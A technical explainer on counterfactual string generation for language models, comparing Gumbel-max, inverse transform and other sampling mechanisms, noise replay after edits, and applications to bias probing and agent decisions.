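A language model computes its probabilities exactly, but a string counterfactual also depends on the mechanism that turns probabilities and noise into a token. In this example, the original model continued "The Louvre is in" with Paris. It gave Paris 0.7, Rome 0.2 and London 0.1, and the edited model gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The table shows the probability that each city would have appeared in this string if the edit had been in place, under four mechanisms that all reproduce both sets of probabilities. The last column gives the share of all strings, whichever city the original model chose, that keep their city after the edit.

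| Mechanism | Paris | Rome | London | Strings that keep their city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.429 | 0.531 | 0.041 | 0.571 |
| Inverse transform, order Paris, Rome, London | 0.429 | 0.571 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Inverse transform, order Paris, London, Rome | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.143 | 0.500 |
| Independent draws | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.340 |

Inverse transform sampling is the interval construction from the four-state patient example, with one stretch of the interval for each token. In the order Paris, London, Rome, London's stretch runs from 0.7 to 0.8 under the original model and from 0.3 to 0.4 under the edited one. A random number of 0.35 therefore gives Paris before the edit and London after it, although the edit did not change London's probability. If London comes first or last in the order, its stretch doesn't move and no Paris string turns into a London string. The counterfactual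 therefore depends on the order of the model's vocabulary, which is arbitrary.

As in the patient example, no amount of sampling can show which row of the table is right, but counterfactual stability helps a little. The edit multiplied the probability of Paris by 0.43, London by 1 and Rome by 3, so stability allows only switches from Paris to London, Paris to Rome and London to Rome. That excludes independent draws, which sometimes turn a Rome string into a Paris string, but the other three rows are all consistent with stability. Out of 100 strings, 30 of the 70 Paris strings and all 20 Rome strings must stay the same. Anywhere from 0 to 10 Paris strings can switch to London, with the same number of London strings switching to Rome to keep the totals right. Under Gumbel-max, this number is 2.9.

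### How often shared Gumbel noise gives the same token twice

The Gumbel figures follow from a formula for the probability that both models choose the same token. It appears in Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, and the waiting-time form of the trick gives a short proof. Let $E_j$ be independent exponential random numbers with mean 1, one for each token. The original model chooses token $i$ if $E_i/p_i$ is the smallest of the ratios $E_j/p_j$, which means that $E_j > E_i\, p_j/p_i$ for every other token $j$. The changed model, with probabilities $p'$, chooses $i$ if $E_j > E_i\, p'_j/p'_i$ for every other $j$. Both conditions hold if

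$$E_j > r_j E_i, \qquad r_j = \max\!\left(\frac{p_j}{p_i}, \frac{p'_j}{p'_i}\right).$$

If $E_i$ equals $t$, each $E_j$ exceeds $r_j t$ with probability $\exp(-r_j t)$, independently of the others. Averaging over $t$ gives

$$P(\text{both choose } i) = \int_0^\infty e^{-t} \prod_{j \ne i} e^{-r_j t}\, dt = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} r_j} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \max(p_j/p_i,\; p'_j/p'_i)} ,$$

where the last step uses the fact that the term for $j = i$ is 1.

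For Paris, the sum is 1 + 2 + 1/3, so both models choose Paris with probability 0.3. For Rome, the sum is 3.5 + 1 + 0.5, which gives 0.2, and for London it is 7 + 6 + 1, which gives 0.071. The two models therefore choose the same city with probability 0.571. Dividing 0.3 by Paris's original probability of 0.7 gives the 0.429 in the table. The edited model must produce London with probability 0.1, and 0.071 of that comes from strings that were already London. Under stability, no Rome string can switch to London, so the other 0.029 must come from Paris strings. This means 4.1% of Paris strings switch to London and 53.1% switch to Rome.

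No mechanism can make two models agree on token $i$ more often than the smaller of $p_i$ and $p'_i$. In the Louvre case, these minimums are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so agreement can't exceed 0.6. In general the limit is $1 - D$, where $D$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' token probabilities. Statisticians call any joint distribution that preserves both models' probabilities a coupling, and one that reaches this limit a maximal coupling. In the Louvre case, Gumbel noise falls 2.9 percentage points short of the limit, entirely because of London. The edit left London's probability unchanged, yet 29% of the London strings turn into Rome strings. So a minimal pair made with Gumbel noise can contain a difference that the intervention did not force.

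How large this excess can become is the subject of Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*. They prove that two samplers with shared Gumbel noise always agree with probability at least

$$\frac{1 - D}{1 + D}.$$

To prove the bound, take a token with $p_i \le p'_i$. Multiplying the top and bottom of the agreement formula by $p_i$ turns each term of the sum into $\max(p_j,\; p'_j\, p_i/p'_i)$, which is at most $\max(p_j, p'_j)$. Both models therefore choose $i$ with probability at least $p_i / \sum_j \max(p_j, p'_j)$. When $p'_i < p_i$, the same argument gives this bound with $p'_i$ on top. The minimums sum to $1 - D$ and the maximums to $1 + D$, so adding the bounds over all tokens gives a floor of $(1 - D)/(1 + D)$. In the Louvre case the floor is 0.6/1.4, or 0.429, and agreement under Gumbel noise is much higher.

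No mechanism achieves maximal coupling for every pair of models. Lorberbom and colleagues proved this, and Daliri and colleagues give a simple argument for it. Suppose one model chooses between Paris and Rome with equal probability, another between Paris and London, and a third between Rome and London. Any two of these models could agree half the time. But each city is impossible for one of the models, so all three can't choose the same city, and at most one pair agrees on any draw of the noise. The three rates of agreement therefore add up to at most 1, while maximal coupling of every pair would require 1.5.

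With real next-token probabilities, Gumbel noise comes closer to the maximum possible agreement than its guaranteed minimum suggests. Daliri and colleagues compared the 27-billion- and 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma model at 32 consecutive positions in a response to each test query, drawing 20,000 pairs of tokens at each position. Agreement was often nearly as high as any coupling allows. They can't fully explain why, but suspect it depends on how quickly the probabilities fall off after the few most likely tokens. Two models of such different sizes presumably differ more than a model and its lightly edited copy, so the disagreement beyond the unavoidable minimum should be a small part of the difference between most strings and their counterfactuals.

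A maximal coupling is easy to construct for one pair of models. It keeps the observed token $i$ with probability $\min(1, p'_i/p_i)$ and otherwise draws a replacement from the tokens that gained probability, in proportion to their gains. A Paris string then stays with probability 0.429 and otherwise becomes a Rome string, and London strings never change. This rule satisfies stability, needs no ordering of the tokens, and changes as few tokens as possible, which seems to be what someone looking for side effects wants. But it needs both lists of probabilities at once, while a structural causal model must determine what every possible model would have produced from the same noise. The three-city argument shows that the rule can't hold at once for all three pairs of an original model, an edited one and a twice-edited one.

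### Choosing a mechanism to suit a purpose

Lorberbom and colleagues treat the choice of mechanism as an optimization problem. Suppose each outcome has a score, such as a patient's health, and we want to estimate how much a treatment changes the average score. Every mechanism gives the same average change in the long run, but with some mechanisms the difference between the treated and untreated scores varies less from pair to pair, so a good estimate needs fewer pairs.

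Their most general mechanism randomly picks one of several hidden clusters, independently of the probabilities, before the Gumbel-max step. Each cluster has its own rule for tilting the probabilities towards some outcomes and away from others. A neural network learns these rules under the constraint that the tilts cancel out on average, so they change the counterfactuals but not the overall probability of each outcome. With one cluster, the mechanism is ordinary Gumbel-max.

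The next table gives the variance of the difference in scores in two of their tests on made-up probabilities. The score is the outcome's number in one test and rises and falls irregularly along the list of outcomes in the other.

| Mechanism | Score rises along the list | Score goes up and down |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 16.51 | 0.83 |
| Gumbel-max | 14.02 | 0.50 |
| Inverse transform | 8.14 | 0.91 |
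| Learned mechanism | 8.76 | 0.21 |
| Best possible for each pair | 8.14 | 0.11 |

Inverse transform sampling is optimal when the outcomes have a natural order that the score follows, and worse than not sharing noise when they don't. Gumbel-max does not depend on the order and gives a modest improvement in both cases. Lorberbom and colleagues also tested their mechanisms on single steps of Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, with 20,000 patients and random scores for the outcomes. The learned mechanisms again had lower variance than the fixed ones.

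This is a good argument when the goal is to estimate an average, because the mechanism is then only a way to save computation. It is weaker when the question is what a particular string would have been. A string usually has no score, and giving steady estimates doesn't make a mechanism more likely to be the one that produced the string. Lorberbom and colleagues accept that no experiment could confirm or reject a choice made this way. They say their method gives modelers "both the freedom and also the responsibility" to pick a criterion. Stability could be one such criterion, but their method enforces it only if the modeler adds it to the objective.

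### What stability lets through

Oberst and Sontag had left open whether Gumbel-max is the only mechanism that always satisfies stability. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, showed that it isn't and questioned whether stability is the right condition.

Their example has three outcomes for a patient: bad, better and best. Without treatment the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and with treatment they are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose doctors know the treatment never makes anyone worse, and an untreated patient had the "better" outcome. Treatment multiplies the probability of "better" by 0.67 and leaves that of "bad" unchanged, so stability allows this patient to have had the "bad" outcome with treatment. By the agreement formula, Gumbel-max moves about 6% of the "better" patients to "bad". Stability permits this because it compares only how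 much the two probabilities grow, not which outcome is worse.

The switch from Paris to London has the same structure. In medicine, an outside fact, the ordering from bad to best, rules out the unwanted switch. It's hard to think of a comparable fact about tokens, except perhaps the engineer's intention that an edit about the Louvre should have nothing to do with London. But a test for side effects is meant to check whether the edit fulfills that intention.

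Haugh and Singal's alternative is to calculate the whole range of answers that the probabilities allow. In their main case, a woman has died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for screening, and a court wants to know how likely it is that she would have lived if the insurer had paid. The cancer's progress is hidden, and the records show only test results, treatment and death. The calculation has three steps:

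1. Sample histories of the hidden cancer that fit the records.
2. Treat the joint probabilities of what happened and what would have happened as unknowns, subject to the condition that they add up to the known totals.
3. Search for the values of the unknowns that make her chance of survival as high as possible, and then for those that make it as low as possible.

An extra assumption such as stability sets some of the unknowns to zero, which narrows the range. If only one mechanism satisfied stability, the highest and lowest values would be equal under that assumption. In the cancer model they still differed, so more than one mechanism satisfies stability.

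The width of the range depended on the case. For a patient with one negative test, then no screening, then death, the probability that screening would have saved her was above 0.85 under every mechanism. The range was about 10 percentage points wide with no added assumption, about 5 assuming stability, and about 1 assuming that better care never leads to a worse outcome. For a patient whose cancer was found and treated just before she died, the lower limit was close to zero and the range was wide until one of these assumptions narrowed it. Haugh and Singal warn that a narrower range is legitimate only if the true mechanism satisfies the added assumption.

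For a single token, the probability that a string with token $i$ would have had token $j$ lies between $\max(0,\, p_i + p'_j - 1)/p_i$ and $\min(p_i,\, p'_j)/p_i$. For a switch from Paris to London, this range is 0 to 0.143, and adding stability doesn't narrow it. The range is much harder to compute for whole strings, because the changed model could have diverged at any position, and each resulting text has its own next-token probabilities over tens of thousands of tokens. Haugh and Singal's model has seven hidden states, and their solver took about two hours for ten periods, although a reformulation let them handle 100 periods in a few hours. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) replaces the solver with formulas for the limits on each transition probability, which makes larger problems practical when the states are visible.

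### The argument from choice theory

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms fit a language model equally well, and defend Gumbel noise with a theory of how people choose. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of each option is a fixed value plus normally distributed random noise, and that the person chooses the option with the strongest impression. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce started from an axiom instead. In its usual form, the axiom is that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. If Paris is three and a half times as likely as Rome when London is available, it must remain so when London is not. Softmax probabilities have this property, because removing a token and rescaling the rest leaves their ratios unchanged.

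Suppose a person chooses among more than two options by adding independent, identically distributed noise to the value of each and taking the largest sum. John Yellott proved in 1977 that if these choices satisfy Luce's axiom for every subset of the options, the noise must be Gumbel. Ravfogel and colleagues apply this to language models, concluding that a sampler that adds independent, identically distributed noise to the logits and takes the largest sum can match the softmax only if the noise is Gumbel.

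The condition about subsets matters because one list of probabilities can't identify the noise. If three tokens have equal logits, for example, any continuous noise will choose each of them a third of the time. A language model produces only one list at each position, and nobody also has it choose from a subset of the tokens, such as Paris and Rome without London. This objection can be met by requiring the same noise distribution to work for every list of logits the model might produce. Lowering a token's logit far enough removes it from the choice, as top-k sampling does, so a sampler that handles all logits correctly also handles all subsets.

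The theorem's other assumptions are harder to defend. It doesn't apply to inverse transform sampling, which uses one random number for the whole vocabulary and adds nothing to the logits, or to Lorberbom and colleagues' mechanism, which involves a hidden choice of cluster. Even Thurstone's normal noise can reproduce any softmax probabilities if the sampler first converts the logits into a suitable set of other scores. The theorem determines which noise to use once someone has decided to add independent noise to the logits, but that decision already rules out most of the rival mechanisms and guarantees stability.

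Daliri and colleagues analyze another mechanism that doesn't depend on token order. Each model has a box of length 1 for every token, filled up to the token's probability. The same series of random darts is used for both models, and each model takes the token of the first dart that lands in a part it has filled. In the Louvre case, this gives the same counterfactuals as Gumbel noise. In general, the two models agree less often than with Gumbel noise, and the mechanism can violate stability. If an edit changes three probabilities from 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, about 8% of the strings with the first token would switch to the second, although the first token's probability grew by the larger factor. Gumbel noise is therefore not the only mechanism that is independent of token order, but requiring stability as well rules out the most obvious competitors.

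Ravfogel and colleagues describe their use of Thurstone as "an appeal to precedent" and call the search for other stable mechanisms an interesting direction for future work. Thurstone's theory is about human judgment, and its noise stands for something in the chooser's mind. A language model's logits contain no such noise, since the network computes the same values every time apart from rounding. The randomness comes from the sampler, which is software that anyone with the code can read.

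### What sampling software does

Researchers commonly run language models with PyTorch, a programming library whose function `torch.multinomial` draws from a list of probabilities. For a single draw, the function generates an exponential random number $E_i$ with mean 1 for each token, divides the token's probability $p_i$ by it, and returns the token with the largest result. That token also has the smallest $E_i/p_i$, so it arrives first in the waiting-time form of the Gumbel-max trick, and the function therefore performs the trick without computing a Gumbel number.

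For a string that a program sampled in this way, Gumbel noise is no longer an assumption. The program drew one random number for each token at each position, and those numbers determine what the edited model would have produced with them. Reading the code can settle the dispute about mechanisms for that string, without any appeal to choice theory or stability. Ravfogel and colleagues report that they sampled their Wikipedia continuations by "multinomial sampling" from the full distribution. If they used this function for one token at a time, their causal model describes what their software did.

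The result doesn't extend to language models in general, because the mechanism depends on the sampling software. The same PyTorch function switches to inverse transform sampling, which uses cumulative probabilities, when a program draws several samples with replacement.

Code outside the function also affects the counterfactual. The nucleus sampling code that Meta published with its Llama models sorts the tokens by probability, draws a position in the sorted list, and returns the token there. Each random number is therefore tied to a rank, such as "most probable token", rather than to a particular token. The edit swaps the ranks of Paris and Rome. If nucleus sampling removes no tokens, replaying the same random numbers through this code turns 86% of the Paris strings into Rome strings and all of the Rome strings into Paris strings. This is a true counterfactual of the software, but it badly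 violates stability. It is also useless for finding side effects, because it would show an edit towards Rome removing Rome from every string that already contained it.

Speculative decoding saves time by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. The standard version accepts or replaces each drafted token by the maximal-coupling rule described above, with the small model in place of the original one. This preserves the large model's probabilities, but the token sampled on a given run depends on which small model made the draft. Daliri and colleagues generated text with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and two different drafters, and the standard method gave different texts with the same random seed. When the large and small models shared Gumbel noise instead, the text was the same with either drafter. A company that serves a model over the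 internet may use either method, or switch between them, and its users could not tell from the probabilities.

Anyone who runs the model can avoid these complications by generating the Gumbel numbers explicitly and saving each one with its token and position. Saving only the random seed is riskier, because the same seed can give a token a different number if the software processes a different batch of texts or runs on a different kind of chip.

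## Replaying the noise after changing a word, 2024 to 2025

Chatzi and colleagues generate the Gumbel numbers explicitly in a sampler they wrote themselves, so they know the noise behind every token of a reply. They can therefore ask how the rest of the reply would have gone if one word had been different, while keeping the language model the same. Their paper came out in September 2024 and appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning in May 2025.

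### Continuing from an altered text

Let $w_1, w_2, \dots$ be the tokens of the original reply and $U_t$ the row of noise at step $t$. Someone replaces the token at step $i$ with another token $w^*$. The counterfactual reply $w'$ is

$$w'_t = \begin{cases} w_t & \text{if } t < i,\\ w^* & \text{if } t = i,\\ \arg\max_{w}\,\big[\,\ell(w;\, w'_{<t}) + U_t(w)\,\big] & \text{if } t > i. \end{cases}$$

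The tokens before the replacement stay the same, because a later word can't affect an earlier one. The replacement overrides the sampler at step $i$, so row $i$ of the noise is not used. From step $i+1$ on, the model computes its logits from the altered text, and the sampler adds the same noise to them as in the original run.

Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the noise table for a 500-token reply would hold about 64 million numbers and take about 256 megabytes at four bytes each. Chatzi and colleagues avoid storing the table by saving the state of the random number generator at each step and recalculating the row of noise when they need it. This works because the same state always gives the same numbers. In PyTorch the state is 16 integers, so the 500-token reply takes 8,000 integers.

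Restarting the random number generator from its saved seed, the number that sets its starting state, does not replay the right noise when the model continues from the middle of a reply. Suppose the original reply begins "My favorite color is blue" and someone replaces "blue", the fifth token. The model must now generate the sixth token, but the restarted generator gives it the random numbers that produced "My", and every later token also gets numbers from five steps too early. Reusing the seed can work if only the prompt changes, because both replies then start from their first token. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, a 2026 paper, describes how a shared seed gives every question the same random numbers at each step, whatever its prompt.

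The algorithm handles top-k and nucleus sampling by choosing only among the tokens that survive the cut. Chatzi and colleagues warn that counterfactual stability, which allows a switch only to a token whose probability grew by a larger factor, may then fail. In an invented example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24 in the original text, and 0.20, 0.42 and 0.38 in the altered one. Without a cut, a reply with B always keeps it, because B's probability grew by the largest factor. If the sampler keeps only the two most probable tokens, it chooses between A and B in the original text and between B and C in the altered one. C took no part in the original choice, so its noise could have been any size, and in about 24% of the replies with B it is large enough for C to win after the change. Stability still holds for the probabilities after the cut, where C rises from zero,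 but not for the model's own probabilities.

### Captain Lyra and Captain Maeve

In their main example, Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct for a short fantasy story, with a happy or sad ending, about a captain. In its story, Captain Lyra searches for the Golden Isle, which grants a wish to whoever finds it. When she touches the treasure, the island fades away, and she realizes that she has lost her crew and family for riches. They then replaced "Lyra" with "Maeve" in the first sentence and had the model continue from there.

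With fresh noise, the wording differs from the original after a few tokens, and the plot changes soon after. A sea goddess appears on the island and vanishes, leaving a box with a message about eternal youth. With the stored noise, the next sentence matches Lyra's story word for word, as does the beginning of the one after it. After that the stories differ, and Maeve uses her wish to bring back a lost love and the story ends happily.

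Chatzi and colleagues take the result as a sign that the model's next-token probabilities are sensitive to small changes. They thought a reader might expect the captain's name to make no difference to the plot. They made three other changes to the first sentence of Lyra's story. Renaming the ship left the text unchanged until Lyra finds the treasure, when a rival captain now arrives and defeats her. Replacing "sea" with "blue" produced another reunion with a lost love. Deleting "trusty" changed only the last few words, which now describe a captain lost at sea instead of one haunted by regrets.

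These stories are only examples, and it would take many stories about each captain to show whether Maeve's tend to end more happily than Lyra's. The size of the difference between two endings is also a poor guide to the size of the change in probabilities that caused it.

### Two thousand chat prompts

Chatzi and colleagues took 2,000 questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations and generated replies with two models of the same size, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Mistral's Ministral-8B-Instruct. In each reply they replaced one randomly chosen token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half, which gave 4,000 altered replies per model. They sampled each replacement from the model's own probabilities at that point, excluding the original token. The model then regenerated everything after the replacement, once with fresh noise and once with the stored noise.

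They compared each regenerated ending with the original by normalized edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, divided by length. Endings from stored noise were closer to the original for both models at a range of temperatures. This was also true with top-k and nucleus sampling, even though both remove the guarantee of stability. With either kind of noise, Llama's endings stayed closer to the originals than Ministral's.

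They repeated the test on Llama with inverse transform sampling, which can violate stability. Replaying its random numbers also kept the endings closer to the original than fresh sampling did, but not as close as replaying Gumbel noise did. So replay can preserve text without stability. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) derives how often inverse transform sampling with a shared random number gives the same token in two continuations whose earlier texts differ. According to the paper, its estimates change considerably depending on how a test alters the probabilities.

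Closeness to the original is the right standard for one of the uses that Chatzi and colleagues propose, in which a user likes most of a reply and wants to change a few words while keeping the rest as similar as possible. But a smaller edit distance doesn't make a counterfactual more accurate.

The noise can also stay the same while the model changes. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compares the quality of several language models by having them answer the same prompts with shared noise. On standard benchmarks, this leads to the same conclusions as ordinary sampling but needs fewer samples. When people or another model judge pairs of replies, however, the ranking of three or more models can differ from the one under ordinary sampling, even with unlimited samples. This is because how often a model wins depends on which replies are paired, and therefore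 on the joint distribution of the models' replies, which their separate probabilities don't determine.

### Fictional people with a different sex or race

Chatzi and colleagues also used replay to look for bias. They asked each model three times, with different seeds, for census records of 50 fictional people. Neither model produced the requested number. Ministral generated 158 records and Llama 127, of which 114 remained after the researchers dropped people with an income of zero. Each record gives a person's age, sex, citizenship, race, ethnicity, marital status, number of children, occupation, income and education, in that order. The researchers changed a person's sex or race and regenerated the text that followed with the stored noise.

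Sex can affect a fictional person's income in two ways. The model may give a woman a lower income than a man with an otherwise identical record, or it may give her a different occupation, which leads to a different income. To measure the total effect, Chatzi and colleagues changed the sex and regenerated every later attribute. To measure the direct effect, they changed the sex, kept the original values of the attributes between sex and income, and regenerated the record from income onwards.

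With Llama, most men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. This held for both the direct and the total effect, although the total effect varied more from person to person. The pattern was not visible in the original records, because men and women had the same median income.

Llama generated records for only 72 men and 55 women, so chance differences in their ages and jobs could easily hide a moderate effect of sex. Comparing each person with their own counterfactual removes much of this random variation, though a large number of fresh records would also have shown the average effect.

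For race, the researchers scored education from 1 for a high school diploma to 5 for a doctorate. With Ministral, people recorded as American Indian or Native Hawaiian would have had more education on average if they had belonged to any other racial category, while Asian Americans would have had less. If the Asian Americans had been Black, their occupations would have shifted from science and engineering towards the humanities. Llama gave similar results. Some comparisons rest on few records, since the 158 people were split among six categories, an average of about 26 each.

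The order of the attributes also affects the results, because education comes last in the record and so, in this causal model, a person's occupation and income can affect their education but not the other way round. In *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, Bynum and Cho (2024) let the user choose the causal order by drawing a graph of causes among sentences, such as one about the weather and one about whether a runner's marathon time will improve. The model picks each sentence from a fixed list, and its input contains only the sentences that the graph marks as its causes. For a counterfactual, Bynum and Cho keep the background sentences and everything that the changed sentence can't affect, then redraw the rest with fresh randomness instead of replaying the sampler's noise. They use the method mainly to create test data for statistical methods that estimate treatment effects, because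 they can generate both outcomes for every fictional patient.

### One extra word shifts all the later noise

Chatzi and colleagues' method ties each noise value to a token and a step, which causes a problem when the regenerated text is longer or shorter than the original. Suppose the original sentence is "She teaches law in Ohio." and an intervention leads the model to write "tax law" instead of "law". The table shows which row of noise each word gets if the rest of the sentence stays the same.

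| Row of noise | Word it selected in the original | Word it would have to select now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | law | tax |
| 4 | in | law |
| 5 | Ohio | in |
| 6 | full stop | Ohio |

The number for "Ohio" in row 5 was large enough for the sampler to choose it over the other states. The sampler now chooses the state with row 6, whose number for "Ohio" is unrelated to the original choice. The word "in" will probably stay, because hardly any other word fits there. But if the model gives Ohio a probability of 0.4 in both sentences, the new sentence will name a different state six times out of ten, even though the intervention did not change the states' probabilities. If the rows had stayed aligned, the state would have been Ohio every time.

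The algorithm prevents this for words that the researcher changes by hand, because it treats the altered beginning as a unit and continues with the row of noise that followed it in the original run. This is why the story without "trusty" could remain the same almost to its end. The shift begins when the model itself writes a phrase of a different length. The Maeve story has "she" where the original says that "Lyra" spots the island, and the two stories separate there. If "Lyra" takes two tokens and "she" takes one, which is plausible because "Lyra" is an uncommon name, all the later noise moved by one step.

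After such a shift, much of the remaining text is effectively resampled. It is still the correct counterfactual under the causal model, which assigns the noise by step. But a reader comparing the two strings can't tell whether a word near the end changed because the intervention affected it or because it was resampled.

De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, describe the same limitation and offer a remedy. Their aim is to make a model give similar answers to differently worded versions of a question, so they generate the answers with shared noise. Instead of a new row at each step, they keep one number for every token in the vocabulary. The token that wins gets a new number, from a list that all the answers share, and the others keep theirs with a small correction. If token $k$ has just won and token $i$ has lost, the new number for $i$ is

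$$g_i^{\text{new}} = F^{-1}\!\left(\frac{F(g_i)}{F(g_k + \log p_k - \log p_i)}\right),$$

where $F$ is the Gumbel distribution function. The correction is necessary because a token that has lost can't have had noise above a certain limit, and the division restores the full range. De Mijolla and colleagues prove that each answer on its own has the same distribution as under ordinary sampling. In the sentence about the law teacher, a large number for "Ohio" would now stay with "Ohio" until the model used the word.

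They tested this on 300 questions and a rephrased version of each, scoring how similar the two answers were in meaning. For Mistral 7B, the average score was 72.0 with independent noise, 78.6 with noise shared by step, and 80.9 with recycled noise. For Llama 3 8B-Instruct, whose answers were already more alike, the scores were 85.6, 86.8 and 87.4. Sharing noise by step gave most of the gain, despite the shifts. Nobody in this work used recycled noise for counterfactuals, and the proof of stability would not apply if they did, because it requires the two models to have identical noise. The correction uses each model's probabilities, so two models that start with the same noise would soon have slightly different noise.

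### Replaying what an action means

In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object that replaying noise token by token preserves tokens regardless of their meaning, a problem that alignment would not solve. They study agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions in an environment such as a game or website. In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the animal. Under Gumbel noise, observing an option always raises its counterfactual probability, so the method makes it more likely that the agent would have faced the lion.

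For example, suppose that in the woods the model gives 0.2 to facing the bear (option 1), 0.5 to hiding (option 2) and 0.3 to running away (option 3). In the jungle, it gives 0.2 to facing the lion (option 2) and 0.4 each to options 1 and 3, which are both cautious. By the formula for how often shared Gumbel noise gives the same token twice, an agent that hid from the bear would have faced the lion with probability 0.4, twice the probability for an agent whose choice in the woods we don't know.

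The same thing happens in multiple-choice tests. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* reports that when Qwen2.5-7B answered all the questions in a pass with the same seed, its answers shifted towards the same letters. The share of each letter varied from pass to pass 11.8 times as much as it would have by chance. Within a pass, the noise favored the same letter, such as B, on every question, regardless of which answer it stood for.

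Pona and colleagues add a variable for the meaning of an action, which they call an abstraction. In the adventure game it could be a label with two values, cautious and courageous. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Find the label of the observed action and infer the noise behind the label, without using the token itself.
2. Apply this noise in the new situation, where each label has a new probability, to get the counterfactual label.
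3. Choose an action that fits the counterfactual label. Each possible action gets its ordinary probability in the new situation, multiplied by the probability that it has this label and rescaled so that the total is one.

In the invented example, a cautious choice has probability 0.8 in both situations. If the label comes from a Gumbel-max draw, it stays the same when the probabilities do, so the agent is certain to be cautious in the jungle too. It picks option 1 or option 3 with probability 0.5 each and never faces the lion. Pona and colleagues prove that averaging their counterfactuals over the noise recovers the probabilities of fresh sampling, which is also true of replaying token noise. Their method needs only samples from the language model, so it works with models whose logits are not public.

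Pona and colleagues tested the abstract method in three settings, each time against token-level counterfactuals with noise inferred from the observed text. The first was MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with notes on which actions are harmful or dishonest, for which they give only examples. In one, the agent chose option 0, which caused physical harm. Replaying the token noise in another scene made option 0 more likely there, while the abstract method raised the probability of the options that cause physical harm in that scene. The comparison is somewhat unfair to token replay when the second scene offers more options than the first, because Pona and colleagues call the noise of the additional options undefined and set it to zero. In the usual causal model, those tokens have random noise like any others.

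The second setting used 250 short biographies that GPT2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, wrote from the first eight tokens of real ones. The intervention shifted the model's internal representations to make it write about women, and the label was the person's profession. In the third setting, GPT2-XL and Llama-3.2-1B continued Reddit comments after the researchers replaced the last token of the prompt, and the label was an emotion. Each test also had a version in which GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, grouped the texts into topics, which were used as the labels. The table gives the share of cases in which the most probable label changed and the share in which the observed label became more probable than under fresh sampling.

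| Texts and label | Label changed, abstract | Label changed, token replay | Label more probable, abstract | Label more probable, token replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, profession | 4% | 40% | 98% | 59% |
| Biographies, topic | 12% | 38% | 98% | 73% |
| Comments (GPT2-XL), emotion | 2% | 32% | 96% | 68% |
| Comments (GPT2-XL), topic | 27% | 54% | 87% | 48% |
| Comments (Llama), emotion | 5% | 37% | 97% | 67% |
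| Comments (Llama), topic | 41% | 67% | 75% | 47% |

The abstract method's low rates of change follow almost directly from its design, because it carries the label over from the original text and the test checks whether the label is still there. The last column is stronger evidence for the objection, because it compares token replay only with fresh sampling. If replay carried over nothing about a text's topic, the observed topic would become more probable in about half the cases. For the comments, it did so in 47% and 48%. Replay did somewhat better for professions and emotions. Much of the original noise evidently has little to do with what a text is about once the wording has changed.

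The choice of method also depends on the question. A study of whether steering a model towards women also changes the professions in its biographies should not use a method that tries to keep the profession the same. The 40% under token replay could include both real effects of the steering and words that the sampler drew again after a shift, and the table doesn't show how much comes from each. The abstract method suits a user who has already decided which feature of the text should carry over. It doesn't allow a close comparison of wording, since everything except the label comes from a fresh sample.

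The labels can also be wrong. The program that recognized professions had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.85, and the one for emotions had 0.63. In one of the examples that Pona and colleagues give against token replay, a reporter from New Jersey becomes, in the replayed version, a law graduate who is now managing editor of a weekly column. The program labeled her an attorney, which counts as a change of profession, though a reader might well call her a journalist. The user must also choose labels that are neither too broad nor too narrow, and estimating their probabilities requires many samples. Pona and colleagues report about four hours on one graphics processor for each combination of model, label and data set.

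Their method also needs a mechanism for choosing the label. In MACHIAVELLI the notes fix the label of every action, so chance plays no part in going from action to label. Read literally, the first step would then infer nothing about the noise, and the method would return the probabilities from fresh sampling. To get the increases that Pona and colleagues report, the noise has to act on the overall probability of each label, through Gumbel-max or some other rule. The labels' probabilities in the two situations don't determine that rule, just as a language model's next-token probabilities don't determine its sampler. The sampler can be identified by reading its code, but no program drew the labels, so their rule can't be found that way.

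The objection is weaker when an agent's output has a fixed format, because a token then keeps its meaning. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) replay token noise for an agent that manages a mobile phone network. An operator types an instruction, and Llama 3 8B-Instruct turns it into a list of settings, such as the number of devices to serve and the traffic load. The network runs with these settings, and the model writes a report on the results. The operator then asks what the report would have been if the instruction had been different.

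Farzaneh and colleagues sample the model's tokens with Gumbel-max, so they know the noise behind them, but they have no record of the random conditions in the phone network. They trained a neural network to estimate these conditions from the recorded settings and measurements, then simulated the phone network with the new settings under the estimated conditions. In 100 tests, the average error in the predicted data rates was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for rerunning the whole system with fresh randomness and 0.33 for doing so in the simulator. The "real" network was itself a more detailed simulation, so they could find the true answer by rerunning it with the new instruction and the same seed. This definition of the truth favors methods that reuse the noise, so the experiment mainly tests whether they could recover the phone network's conditions from its measurements.

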